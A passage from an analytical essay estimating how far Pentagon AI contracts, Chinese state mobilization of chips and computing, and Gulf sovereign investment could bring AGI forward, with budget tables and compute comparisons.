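On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and a startup called Reflection. It did not disclose what it would pay, and some of the companies had not yet signed formal contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Nvidia's deal covers its Nemotron models, not its chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a July letter to Hegseth that Congress had not received details of the contracts either.

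These deals require little new computing capacity. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that the Pentagon can put the models on secure clouds that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle already run for the government. The cloud companies may therefore earn more from classified AI than the developers do.

Intelligence purchases are harder to trace. Anthropic says that intelligence agencies use Claude and that it was the first frontier developer to supply custom models to national security customers, but it gives no prices. American intelligence agencies publish little beyond their total budgets, which came to roughly $115 billion in the 2026 request. That total limits the size of a hidden AI project, since a Manhattan-sized one, at $122 billion a year, would exceed it. A secret program of a few billion dollars could fit, but it would still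 need chips from the same suppliers as everyone else.

### How much defense matters to the developers

The best figures on what a developer earns from defense come from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which led to the company's blacklisting. In March 2026, Anthropic's head of public sector sales told a court that the company would lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic expected more than $500 million in revenue from the whole public sector in 2026. Its total annualized revenue was about $14 billion in February 2026.

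| Income | Amount | Developer's annual revenue at the time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, money obligated under the 2025 agreement | $2 million | $10 billion | 0.02% |
| OpenAI, if the Pentagon paid half the ceiling each year | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |
| Anthropic, existing and expected defense contracts | $150 million | $14 billion | 1% |
| Anthropic, expected public sector total | $500 million | $14 billion | 4% |

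OpenAI's revenue figure comes from Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), and the company's sales have since grown several-fold. The defense money is also small compared with research costs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, so $100 million a year would have covered 2 percent of it.

The government often gets low prices, too. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency, according to the General Services Administration (2025). The Pentagon says 1.3 million of its employees have used its AI portal, GenAI.mil. If it paid $25 a month for each of them, it would spend $390 million a year, divided among several suppliers.

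The Pentagon also tends to adopt products after private customers do. GenAI.mil gained ChatGPT and Grok almost nine months after it opened (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). An official who pays for Claude at home said that 20 minutes with Claude there accomplished what took four hours on government systems (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official also reported being unable to build AI agents on the portal or connect other software to it. The Pentagon says that its staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, but if the official is right, many of them must be quite simple.

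### The 2027 request

For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $1.1 trillion in discretionary funds (ordinary annual appropriations) and $350 billion in mandatory funds, which depend on reconciliation. The mandatory funds include $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance initiative, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). This probably overlaps almost entirely with the nearly $55 billion sought for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, so adding the two figures would count most of the money twice.

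Very little of what the Pentagon calls AI spending goes to frontier research.

| Item | Amount | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance, 2027 request | $53.6 billion | Drones and related systems |
| AI Arsenal, 2027 request | $29.5 billion | Supercomputers and secure data centers |
| Autonomy and AI systems, 2026 request | $13.4 billion | Uncrewed vehicles and supporting software |
| AI and automation, part of the 2026 request above | $200 million | AI and automation specifically |
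| War Data Platform, order placed in July 2026 | $821 million | Data integration, cybersecurity and user support |
| Four developers' 2025 agreements | $800 million in ceilings | Prototypes using existing models |

The 2026 figures come from MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the data platform order went to the consulting firm Accenture. That order is worth slightly more than all four developers' ceilings combined. The AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, but its programs and contracts did not change, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

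A developer could train models on the AI Arsenal's computers if the Pentagon allowed it. Spending all $29.5 billion on frontier AI in one year would gain about nine days, assuming compute grows fivefold a year and prices don't rise. If prices did rise, with an elasticity of supply of 0.5, the gain would be three days.

If the military instead used the machines to analyze intelligence and run its own software, the purchase could slow frontier AI slightly, because higher prices would leave private buyers with 2.6 percent fewer chips at the same elasticity, a loss of about six days of growth. The Pentagon also hopes that private money will pay for much of its computing. In January 2026 Hegseth promised data centers on military land and said the department would draw on "hundreds of billions of dollars in private capital", according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes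 Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

### Congress after the elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January, which makes the $350 billion in mandatory funds much less likely. Republicans could approve the funds without Democratic votes only before then, and as of November 17 they had not agreed on a bill. Senate Republicans had approved a resolution a week earlier urging passage before the new Congress begins, but according to Legal 500, absences among departing members could make the votes unreliable.

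The discretionary budget is also stalled. A House committee passed a defense bill in June that largely followed the administration's total. In the Senate, Democrats object to the total and to the war with Iran. Patty Murray, who will chair the Senate Appropriations Committee, has indicated she prefers another short stopgap until her party is in charge.

Congress may pass a stopgap funding bill for the rest of the fiscal year. That would probably hold the drone group's funding near last year's $225 million and keep the Pentagon from starting the AI Arsenal, unless Congress wrote in exceptions. Even a full-year bill would have to fit programs from the mandatory request into the discretionary budget, where they would compete for money with munitions and missile defense.

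### The precedent of early computer chips

Defense demand has sped up a commercial technology before. In the late 1950s, Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the integrated circuit, which puts several electronic components on one chip. Few commercial customers would pay for it at first, but the designers of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo guidance computer needed small, light and reliable electronics, and they accepted the high price and the risk. Their orders gave manufacturers practice, which lowered costs until the chips were cheap enough for ordinary computers.

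The economist John Tilton published the standard figures in 1971. The defense share includes NASA's purchases.

| Year | Average price of an integrated circuit | Defense share of US production |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1963 | $31.60 | 94% |
| 1965 | $8.33 | 72% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 37% |

The government does not play this role in AI today, because private customers arrived first. The Pentagon would have to spend about $86 billion a year to account for even 20 percent of Nvidia's data-center sales at their latest rate. If 80 percent of the AI Arsenal's budget went to Nvidia hardware, it would account for about 5 percent of those sales.

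Early demand could still help a technology or company that private buyers consider too risky. Reflection had not yet released a model when the Pentagon chose it in May, so a defense contract could make a difference to its funding. The military could also be the first buyer of unusual AI chips or small nuclear reactors. These would bring AGI forward only if they became useful to commercial developers before AGI would have arrived anyway.

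### DARPA and help with security

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, is a more likely source of new ideas than a contract to use ChatGPT. It started funding the main American AI laboratories in the 1960s. In the early 1980s it began paying for MOSIS, a service that let university researchers share the cost of manufacturing experimental chips. It also spent about $1 billion over a decade on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to develop machine intelligence for uses such as self-driving vehicles. The program advanced parallel computing but fell well short of its AI goals.

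DARPA's whole budget is a little over $4 billion a year, about 0.6 percent of the four companies' capital spending in 2026. But good research can have large effects for its cost. Suppose a DARPA project made AI algorithms 20 percent more efficient, while compute grew fivefold a year and other algorithmic progress raised efficiency threefold a year. The project would save ln 1.2 / ln 15 = 0.067 years, or about three and a half weeks. That is more than the AI Arsenal could achieve, provided that the researchers published the method and companies would not soon have found it themselves.

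Intelligence agencies can also help developers protect their models from theft. This might preserve an American lead over China, but it would not by itself make American models improve faster.

### If private investment fell

A defense customer would be more valuable in a slump. If the Pentagon paid a struggling developer $2 billion a year, the company could employ 1,000 people at an average cost of $1 million and spend the other $1 billion on computing. The computing budget would rent about 10,000 chips at the price Google pays SpaceX, or several times as many if rental prices collapsed. The money could keep a research team together, but it would not pay for ever-larger training runs.

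Defense customers are not always dependable either. DARPA cut its AI funding sharply in the late 1980s, when it was disappointed with the field and commercial interest was fading. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic over their dispute, and the administration banned defense contractors from doing even non-military business with the company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

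Anthropic's chief financial officer said these actions could cost the company "multiple billions" in 2026, more than ten times what its head of public sector sales said it would lose in defense contracts. The executives were asking a court for relief, so they had reason to stress the damage, and the company's sales have kept growing rapidly. Even so, a developer that relied on the Pentagon during a slump would face political risk as well as market risk.

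### Diverted researchers

Defense work may even delay AGI if it occupies people who would otherwise improve general models. Companies have to adapt models to isolated networks, test them for military tasks and support users whose data they may not be allowed to bring back to their labs. Under the 2025 agreements, developers must also take part in exercises to forecast the risks of future models, according to The Intercept.

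If a developer moved 5 percent of its researchers to such work and its algorithms improved 5 percent more slowly as a result, it would fall behind by about a week for every year this continued, given the growth rates above. The roughly $100 million it might earn would not quickly replace those researchers. The loss would be smaller if the company mostly assigned engineers who help customers use finished products, as many of the known contracts seem to require.

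The early chip industry offers some support for this concern. Robert Noyce, a founder of Fairchild, gladly sold chips to the military but took little of its research money because he wanted his engineers to work on products for a wider market. Some AI researchers also object to military work for moral reasons. In the week of the May agreements, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work. A developer that loses such people to a rival or another field also loses research time.

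## Can China's state mobilization bring AGI sooner?

China's government can steer banks, utilities and telecom companies far more directly than Washington can, but it is unlikely to bring the world's first AGI forward this decade. It is short of advanced chips, not money. If it had pooled all the AI computing power it officially counted in September 2026, the pool would still have been about five months behind OpenAI's fleet. Mobilization could do more to help Chinese developers catch up.

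### How Beijing mobilizes

The central government sets priorities in five-year plans, and ministries, provinces and state-owned companies carry them out. The fifteenth plan, for 2026–30, calls for a national computing network and more data centers in the west, where power is cheap, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*.

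Much of the money passes through guidance funds, state funds that try to draw in other investors. In January 2026, three Shanghai funds chose 17 smaller funds for chips, medicine and AI. They planned to contribute 4.71 billion yuan ($677 million) toward a total of 22.89 billion, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). The total is nearly five times their contribution, but some of the other investors may also be state-owned.

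The national chip fund works on a larger scale. Its third phase has 19 investors, led by the Finance Ministry with a 17 percent stake, Che reported in the *South China Morning Post*. State banks and local governments' investment firms supply much of the rest. Fortune (2024) reported that the earlier phases had mixed results, with notable failures and corruption scandals.

Known payments are far below the fund's 344 billion yuan of capital. The fund planned to start with 93 billion yuan for makers of chip materials and tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts Big Fund III spending*. But TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) gives amounts for only two investments by August 2026, which total 750 million yuan, or 0.2 percent of the capital. The larger investment, 450 million yuan, went to a company that makes machines for stacking chips and memory, where China's shortage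 is worst. The fund has probably spent much more without publishing the sums.

A separate national AI fund started in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. The chip fund is one of its founding investors, so the two totals overlap.

Cheap power helps less than the price difference suggests. Data centers in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan (4.8 cents) a kilowatt-hour, less than half the price around Beijing or Shanghai. Running a chip that draws one kilowatt, including cooling, would cost $550–600 less a year there, or about 3 percent of the $20,000 that Huawei's best AI chip probably costs. The grid also limits how much power western China can supply. According to Caixin Global's *China's AI boom is rewiring its power grid* (2026), the grid is a bigger technical problem than the total amount of electricity.

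### Budgets that outrun the chips

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centers. State carriers such as China Mobile would run most of them, and domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, according to *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (Tom's Hardware). Long-term government bonds and state investment would pay for most of the network, according to *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* (The Decoder).

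Officials had already projected the USD 295 billion total in January 2025, according to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). The table spreads the funds and the network plan over five years.

| Source of money | Annual size | Share of $730 billion |
|---|---|---|
| National computing network | about $59 billion | 8% |
| National chip fund, third phase | about $10 billion | 1.4% |
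| National AI fund | about $1.7 billion | 0.2% |
| Chinese companies' AI capex, 2027 forecast | $147 billion | 20% |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | $730 billion | 100% |

The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* reports the company forecast, which comes from the research firm Bernstein and may include some of the state carriers' spending. Chinese data centers also cost less to build because of lower wages, cheaper components and subsidies (Lenta.ru, *Партнер России потратит почти 300 миллиардов долларов на развитие ИИ*, 2026), so each dollar buys more than the comparison suggests.

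The state could not spend the money much faster, because 80 percent of the computing network's technology must be Chinese. Construction can go only as fast as Huawei and its domestic rivals can make chips. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, expects $12 billion in revenue from them in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The network's yearly budget is five times that.

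### Huawei's output in H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. At that rate, Nvidia would ship as much computing power in two weeks as Huawei makes in a year. Huawei's output for the year would be about half of what OpenAI alone was using in December 2025.

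Huawei depends on several kinds of memory. The last column of the table divides Epoch AI's total by the chips' arithmetic speeds.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
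| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only about 120,000 H100-equivalents, equal to half a percent of Nvidia's output, therefore combine Chinese-made chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage when a trained model processes a user's prompt, so many of Huawei's chips will be more useful for running AI services than for training.

Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on smuggling and on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to produce the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's expected output that year.

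The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports a similar forecast, that CXMT's memory would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026. Both estimates rely on SemiAnalysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

Smuggling could increase Huawei's compute production, but not enough to overtake Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as its Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still produce about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

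### SMIC's wafers and yield

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is not the main constraint for now. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates its capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculates that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend processors a month. Other customers also want those wafers, including Huawei's rival Cambricon, which is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

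Many of SMIC's processors do not work. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of good processors is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimeter and A is the processor's area. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimeters work, which implies that D is about 0.0026. At that rate, 18 percent of the 665-square-millimeter dies in the Ascend 910C would work, and 35 percent of the 400-square-millimeter dies in the 950. Huawei probably chose smaller dies for this reason. SMIC also takes around eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three for similar processes.

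Converting Huawei's output to H100-equivalents probably overstates it. The 910C is rated at about 80 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60 percent as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

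### Imports under export controls

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. China's chip imports rose 52 percent in the first five months of 2026, to $238 billion, but that is not evidence that many AI chips reached China. The total covers all chips, including memory for phones, and memory prices have soared.

Beijing's preference for domestic chips may be making the shortage worse. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the Nvidia H200 far better for training than anything else available in China. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed, and a million of them would more than double the compute Huawei adds in 2026. To the extent that Beijing, rather than American law, keeps such chips out, it is giving up compute now to build an industry that might supply more later.

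### The lithography project

China's attempt to build its own extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine is its closest equivalent to a Manhattan Project, and some of the people involved call it that. EUV machines use very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and has to expose the same layer repeatedly, which adds cost and errors. Its best process in mass production fits half as many transistors per unit area as the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

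The EUV project is secret, state-led and based in Shenzhen, according to a Reuters account in StratNews Global's *China's Manhattan Project targets semiconductors*. It belongs to a six-year program under Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Communist Party's science and technology commission and is a confidant of President Xi Jinping. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes. Engineers built a prototype using parts from older ASML machines. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

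A Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing an EUV lithography machine but gave no date (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026)). The Chinese EUV technology that outsiders can see suggests that volume production is far off. That month, the startup Langdao Silex displayed an unlit light source and claimed it could produce 15 watts. ASML moved to 250-watt sources in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. The Shenzhen project may have better equipment than a startup shows at a trade fair. Even so, if its prototype made chips in 2030 and a fab then took the usual three to five years to build and reach full output, large numbers of AI chips would not arrive until 2033 to 2035.

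Domestic DUV machines are much closer. A state-owned company, Aishengna, has begun production and plans about five machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. ASML plans to ship about 130 comparable systems in 2026. A bill in the US Congress would stop ASML from selling to SMIC, CXMT and Huawei or servicing the machines they have, according to BIN.ua's *Конкурент ASML*. The Chinese machines would be useful mainly as insurance against losing ASML's sales and service.

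### State-built computing centers and idle capacity

China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. By the end of September 2026 it had 2.59 million, 146 percent more than a year earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly one H100-equivalent if the figures use 16-bit precision, as an earlier official count did (Tao 2025, *China's AI compute centers*).

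Huawei could not have supplied the whole increase of a million in nine months. Chips from other Chinese designers and from abroad may account for the difference, or officials may have counted more centers.

This capacity is scattered. China has 52 centers with more than 10,000 AI chips each. Even if these centers held all of the country's AI compute, they would average only 50,000 H100-equivalents each, while the largest American site probably holds over a million. The biggest pool in the state's supercomputing network, in Zhengzhou, has about 100,000 chips, and the whole network has 250,000, according to *Core node of national supercomputing network goes online in Zhengzhou* (Wu, 2026). If each chip is as fast as an Ascend 950, the Zhengzhou pool equals 50,000 H100s. That is five times the size of Lux, the Genesis Mission's first supercomputer, but a small fraction of the size of a private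 frontier cluster. The Zhengzhou pool serves universities and small companies as well as developers of large models, according to ECNS's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026).

Local governments also built more centers than were needed. By early 2025 the Chinese outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr had reported that up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was unused. Demand has since grown enormously, but officials still worry about waste. In October 2026 Xi praised a computing hub in Inner Mongolia and warned against "disorderly expansion", according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*.

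Beijing's remedy is to let users anywhere book computing power wherever it is idle. At the end of 2025, its trial platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule only 110,000 petaflops, 7 percent of the national total. A November 2026 plan calls for a unified national platform and faster links between hubs, according to Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks* (2026).

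Better scheduling could gain China some time. If a fifth of its computing capacity were busy 30 percent of the time and the rest 60 percent, raising that fifth to 60 percent would add 11 percent to the work done, equal to about six weeks of growth at China's recent rate.

Joining distant centers for one training run is harder. Liu Yunjie, a network scientist, reports tests in which sites 2,000 kilometers apart trained a model at 98 percent of the efficiency of a single site. He was writing in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal to argue for a national network. The result also depends heavily on the size of the model and how often the sites exchange data. The faster of the two standard link speeds in the November plan is 800 gigabits per second. A single link at that speed would take 40 seconds to send one set of changes for a 2-trillion-parameter model, so operators would need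 many links in parallel or long gaps between exchanges.

### Is Beijing aiming at AGI?

Most of the public evidence suggests that the state cares more about spreading AI throughout the economy than about building AGI first. "AI Plus", a State Council policy from August 2025, aims for 90 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes AI in China as general-purpose infrastructure meant to raise productivity as growth slows.

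The computing plans fit this reading. According to City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push*, the industry ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800 exaflops. That is about 10 million H100-equivalents, and reaching it by the end of 2030 would take growth of only 37 percent a year. Liu Wenqiang of a state research center expects inference to take 85 percent of the country's AI compute by then. A $37 billion data-center project is in Wuhu, near Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing, to give users in those cities faster answers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers*.

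Some of Beijing's reasons for building data centers have little to do with AI's abilities. Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) argues that the government wants data centers to use up surplus wind and solar power.

Some evidence suggests greater ambition. The government's 2026 work report made very large computing clusters a national priority. American Affairs notes that some Chinese researchers, particularly at start-ups that develop models, share the common American view that scaling up language models leads to AGI, though Chinese opinion is more divided. The EUV project shows that Beijing can run a secret crash program when it considers a technology vital, so the lack of an announced AGI project is weak evidence that none exists.

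The two aims also overlap. A data center built to serve factories can run AI agents that write code or do research, and a government that saw AGI coming could redirect it toward AGI. But a secret AGI project would still need chips. If it had taken every Ascend chip made in 2026, it would have gained only half of what OpenAI was using in 2025.

### Pooled compute in "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes such a turn toward AGI. In it, China starts with about 12 percent of the world's AI compute. In mid-2026 the Communist Party nationalizes AI research and merges the leading labs around the fictional company DeepCent, which soon controls half of China's compute, according to the notes in Knowt's *AI 2027*. New chips, whether Chinese or smuggled, go to a single site, the Centralized Development Zone. The zone comes to hold millions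 of chips and 10 percent of the world's AI compute, according to the summary copied in Scrapbox's *AI2027*.

The scenario's starting share for China was reasonable. OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower* reports that the usual estimate in 2025 was 15 percent, while China's official total for the end of that year is 8 percent of all the H100-equivalents sold worldwide by then. The scenario also put Chinese chips about three years behind, close to Epoch AI's current estimate of three to four years.

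No project like the zone was publicly known by December 2026. At the growth rates used earlier, the United States had about 36 million H100-equivalents in September and the world had about 48 million. A zone with 10 percent of the world total would need 4.8 million, nearly twice China's official nationwide count. Half of China's compute would be 1.3 million, about ten times what the state's supercomputing network holds if the network's chips match the Ascend 950.

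The labs have not merged either. In July ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* still treated Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen as rivals, any of which might build China's next leading model. DeepSeek has taken money from state-backed investors but is preparing to list in Shanghai, according to Forkast. That is closer to the American pattern of private companies with state support than to nationalization. Beijing has concentrated on connecting data centers that have many different owners, and its largest known pool of connected centers is open to outside users.

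### Catching up and getting there first

Chinese state mobilization brings the world's first AGI sooner only if it speeds up Chinese developers by more than their lag behind American ones. If they trail by 12 months and the state speeds them up by 10, they still finish two months after the Americans. But if the state speeds them up by 18 months, the first AGI arrives six months earlier.

Pooling compute could save China a lot of time compared with leaving it spread among developers. If its largest developer had a tenth of the national compute, a project with half would have five times as much, equal to 21 months of growth at China's recent rate. But the project would still trail OpenAI, which had about 4.3 million H100-equivalents in September if its fleet kept growing 3.3-fold a year. The project would be a year behind that level with half of China's compute and five months behind with all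 of it. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which the official figures may not count. However, as long as American fleets grow 3.3-fold a year and China's compute grows 2.5-fold, the gap widens by about three months every year.

Chinese models have stayed closer to the frontier than Chinese computing power has. Anthropic, in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, attributes this to talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has an interest in that explanation because it competes with Chinese AI developers and campaigns for tighter controls. If it is right, much of what keeps China close would not help it lead, because a developer cannot distill a model that nobody has built yet. Theft also requires someone else to build the model first. In the "AI 2027" scenario, China keeps up by stealing the leading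 American model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

China could reach AGI first if ideas matter more than chips. Even if China pooled half its compute, its researchers would need algorithms about 3.3 times as efficient as OpenAI's to make up for OpenAI's lead in compute. That is roughly a year's progress at the slower rate used earlier. They would also have to keep those algorithms secret, a change for labs that have published many of their models and methods. Their shortage of compute gives them a strong reason to look for more efficient algorithms. The state could help by funding unusual research, but its plans mostly fund infrastructure.

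A long pause or a war over Taiwan that cut off their chips, for example, might also stop or slow American developers. China could then take the lead without speeding up. With nobody else pushing ahead, its mobilization would bring AGI sooner than it would otherwise arrive, though perhaps not sooner than today's private plans would.

The third possibility is that AGI takes until the 2030s. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. By then chips might hold China back less, and its ability to build power plants and data centers quickly would matter more. State spending on memory and lithography now would have helped make that possible.

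China's policies can also affect progress at the frontier while its own labs trail. If those labs published methods that made everyone's algorithms 10 percent more efficient, the world would gain about two weeks at the growth rates used earlier. Doubling Huawei's 2026 output would raise the combined production of Huawei and Nvidia by less than 4 percent, a gain of about five days at the same rates, and the extra chips would go to developers who are not in the lead. CXMT's expansion could help American labs indirectly, because each phone or laptop that uses Chinese memory leaves Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron more capacity to make HBM. Beijing's pressure on Chinese companies to buy Huawei chips could also help American labs, because it leaves more Nvidia chips for other buyers.

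## What does Gulf state money add?

The Gulf states have oil wealth and, unlike China, permission to buy the best American chips. So far their money has probably brought AGI forward by days at most, because much of it goes to companies and chips that other investors would have funded. It could speed up AGI more if private financing became scarce, or if American data centers ran so short of power that chips sat idle.

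### Sovereign wealth and tax money

The large sovereign wealth funds of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar, which invest state savings, manage close to $6 trillion, according to Ma's *Data centers under fire test Gulf sovereign AI ambitions*. Two percent of that each year would match a Manhattan Project-sized AI budget. Most of the money is already invested elsewhere, but rulers can commit the rest without a legislative vote. The Saudi crown prince chairs Humain, the kingdom's AI company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the UAE's counterpart to Humain.

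Gulf state funds expect a return, unlike the Manhattan Project, so they often buy shares that other investors also want. The Gulf states also depend on American companies for chips, chip designs and often the people who run the data centers.

Some of the headline sums cover far more than AI. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May 2026 that his country had committed $1.4 trillion to the United States over a decade, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). That sum includes money for energy and manufacturing.

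### Planned and working capacity

The UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, announced during President Trump's visit in May 2025, is planned to hold 5 GW of data centers. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with American partners including OpenAI and Oracle, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

Only 200 MW of that is due in 2026. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that officials gave a figure of 500 MW in June, but later reports returned to 200 MW. In August, an executive at Khazna, the company building the site, said that workers had enclosed two 100 MW buildings within about a year of the announcement and that customers would get them in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026).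 The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that it was still unclear at the end of October how far the first phase had progressed.

Humain has more computing capacity in use but less under construction at any one site. Its system of AMD chips had begun serving customers by the end of August, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026). Humain also runs a cloud service on Nvidia chips. The investment firm Brookfield reaffirmed its $20 billion partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund a week after Iranian drones hit data centers elsewhere in the Gulf.

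| Program | Plan | Next step | Working by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus | 5 GW | 200 MW due in 2026 | None confirmed |
| Humain with AMD | Up to 250 MW in two to three years | First 25 MW | Yes, up to 25 MW |
| Humain with Nvidia, October 2026 deal | 84 MW | 14 MW due in late 2026, the rest from mid-2027 | Earlier Nvidia systems, size undisclosed |
| Humain and DataVolt at Neom | 360 MW | 100 MW, opening from late 2027 | None |
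| Qatar with Brookfield | $20 billion | No megawatts known | None known |

The Saudi targets far exceed the orders. Humain wants 1.7 GW in 2027 and 3 GW by 2030, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). In late 2025 it planned to install up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years, some of them in the United States, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. The October 2026 deal covers about 27,000 chips, or 4.5 percent of the 600,000, and the two companies have not yet signed final agreements for three-quarters of those 27,000.

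Licenses are a better guide than plans, though they only set a maximum. On November 19, 2025, the US government let G42 and Humain each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the two licenses together allow 175,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what OpenAI was using a month later. Humain received its first Nvidia shipment in late 2025 and the UAE had its first batch by May 2026, but neither government said how many chips had arrived.

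### Capital for American developers

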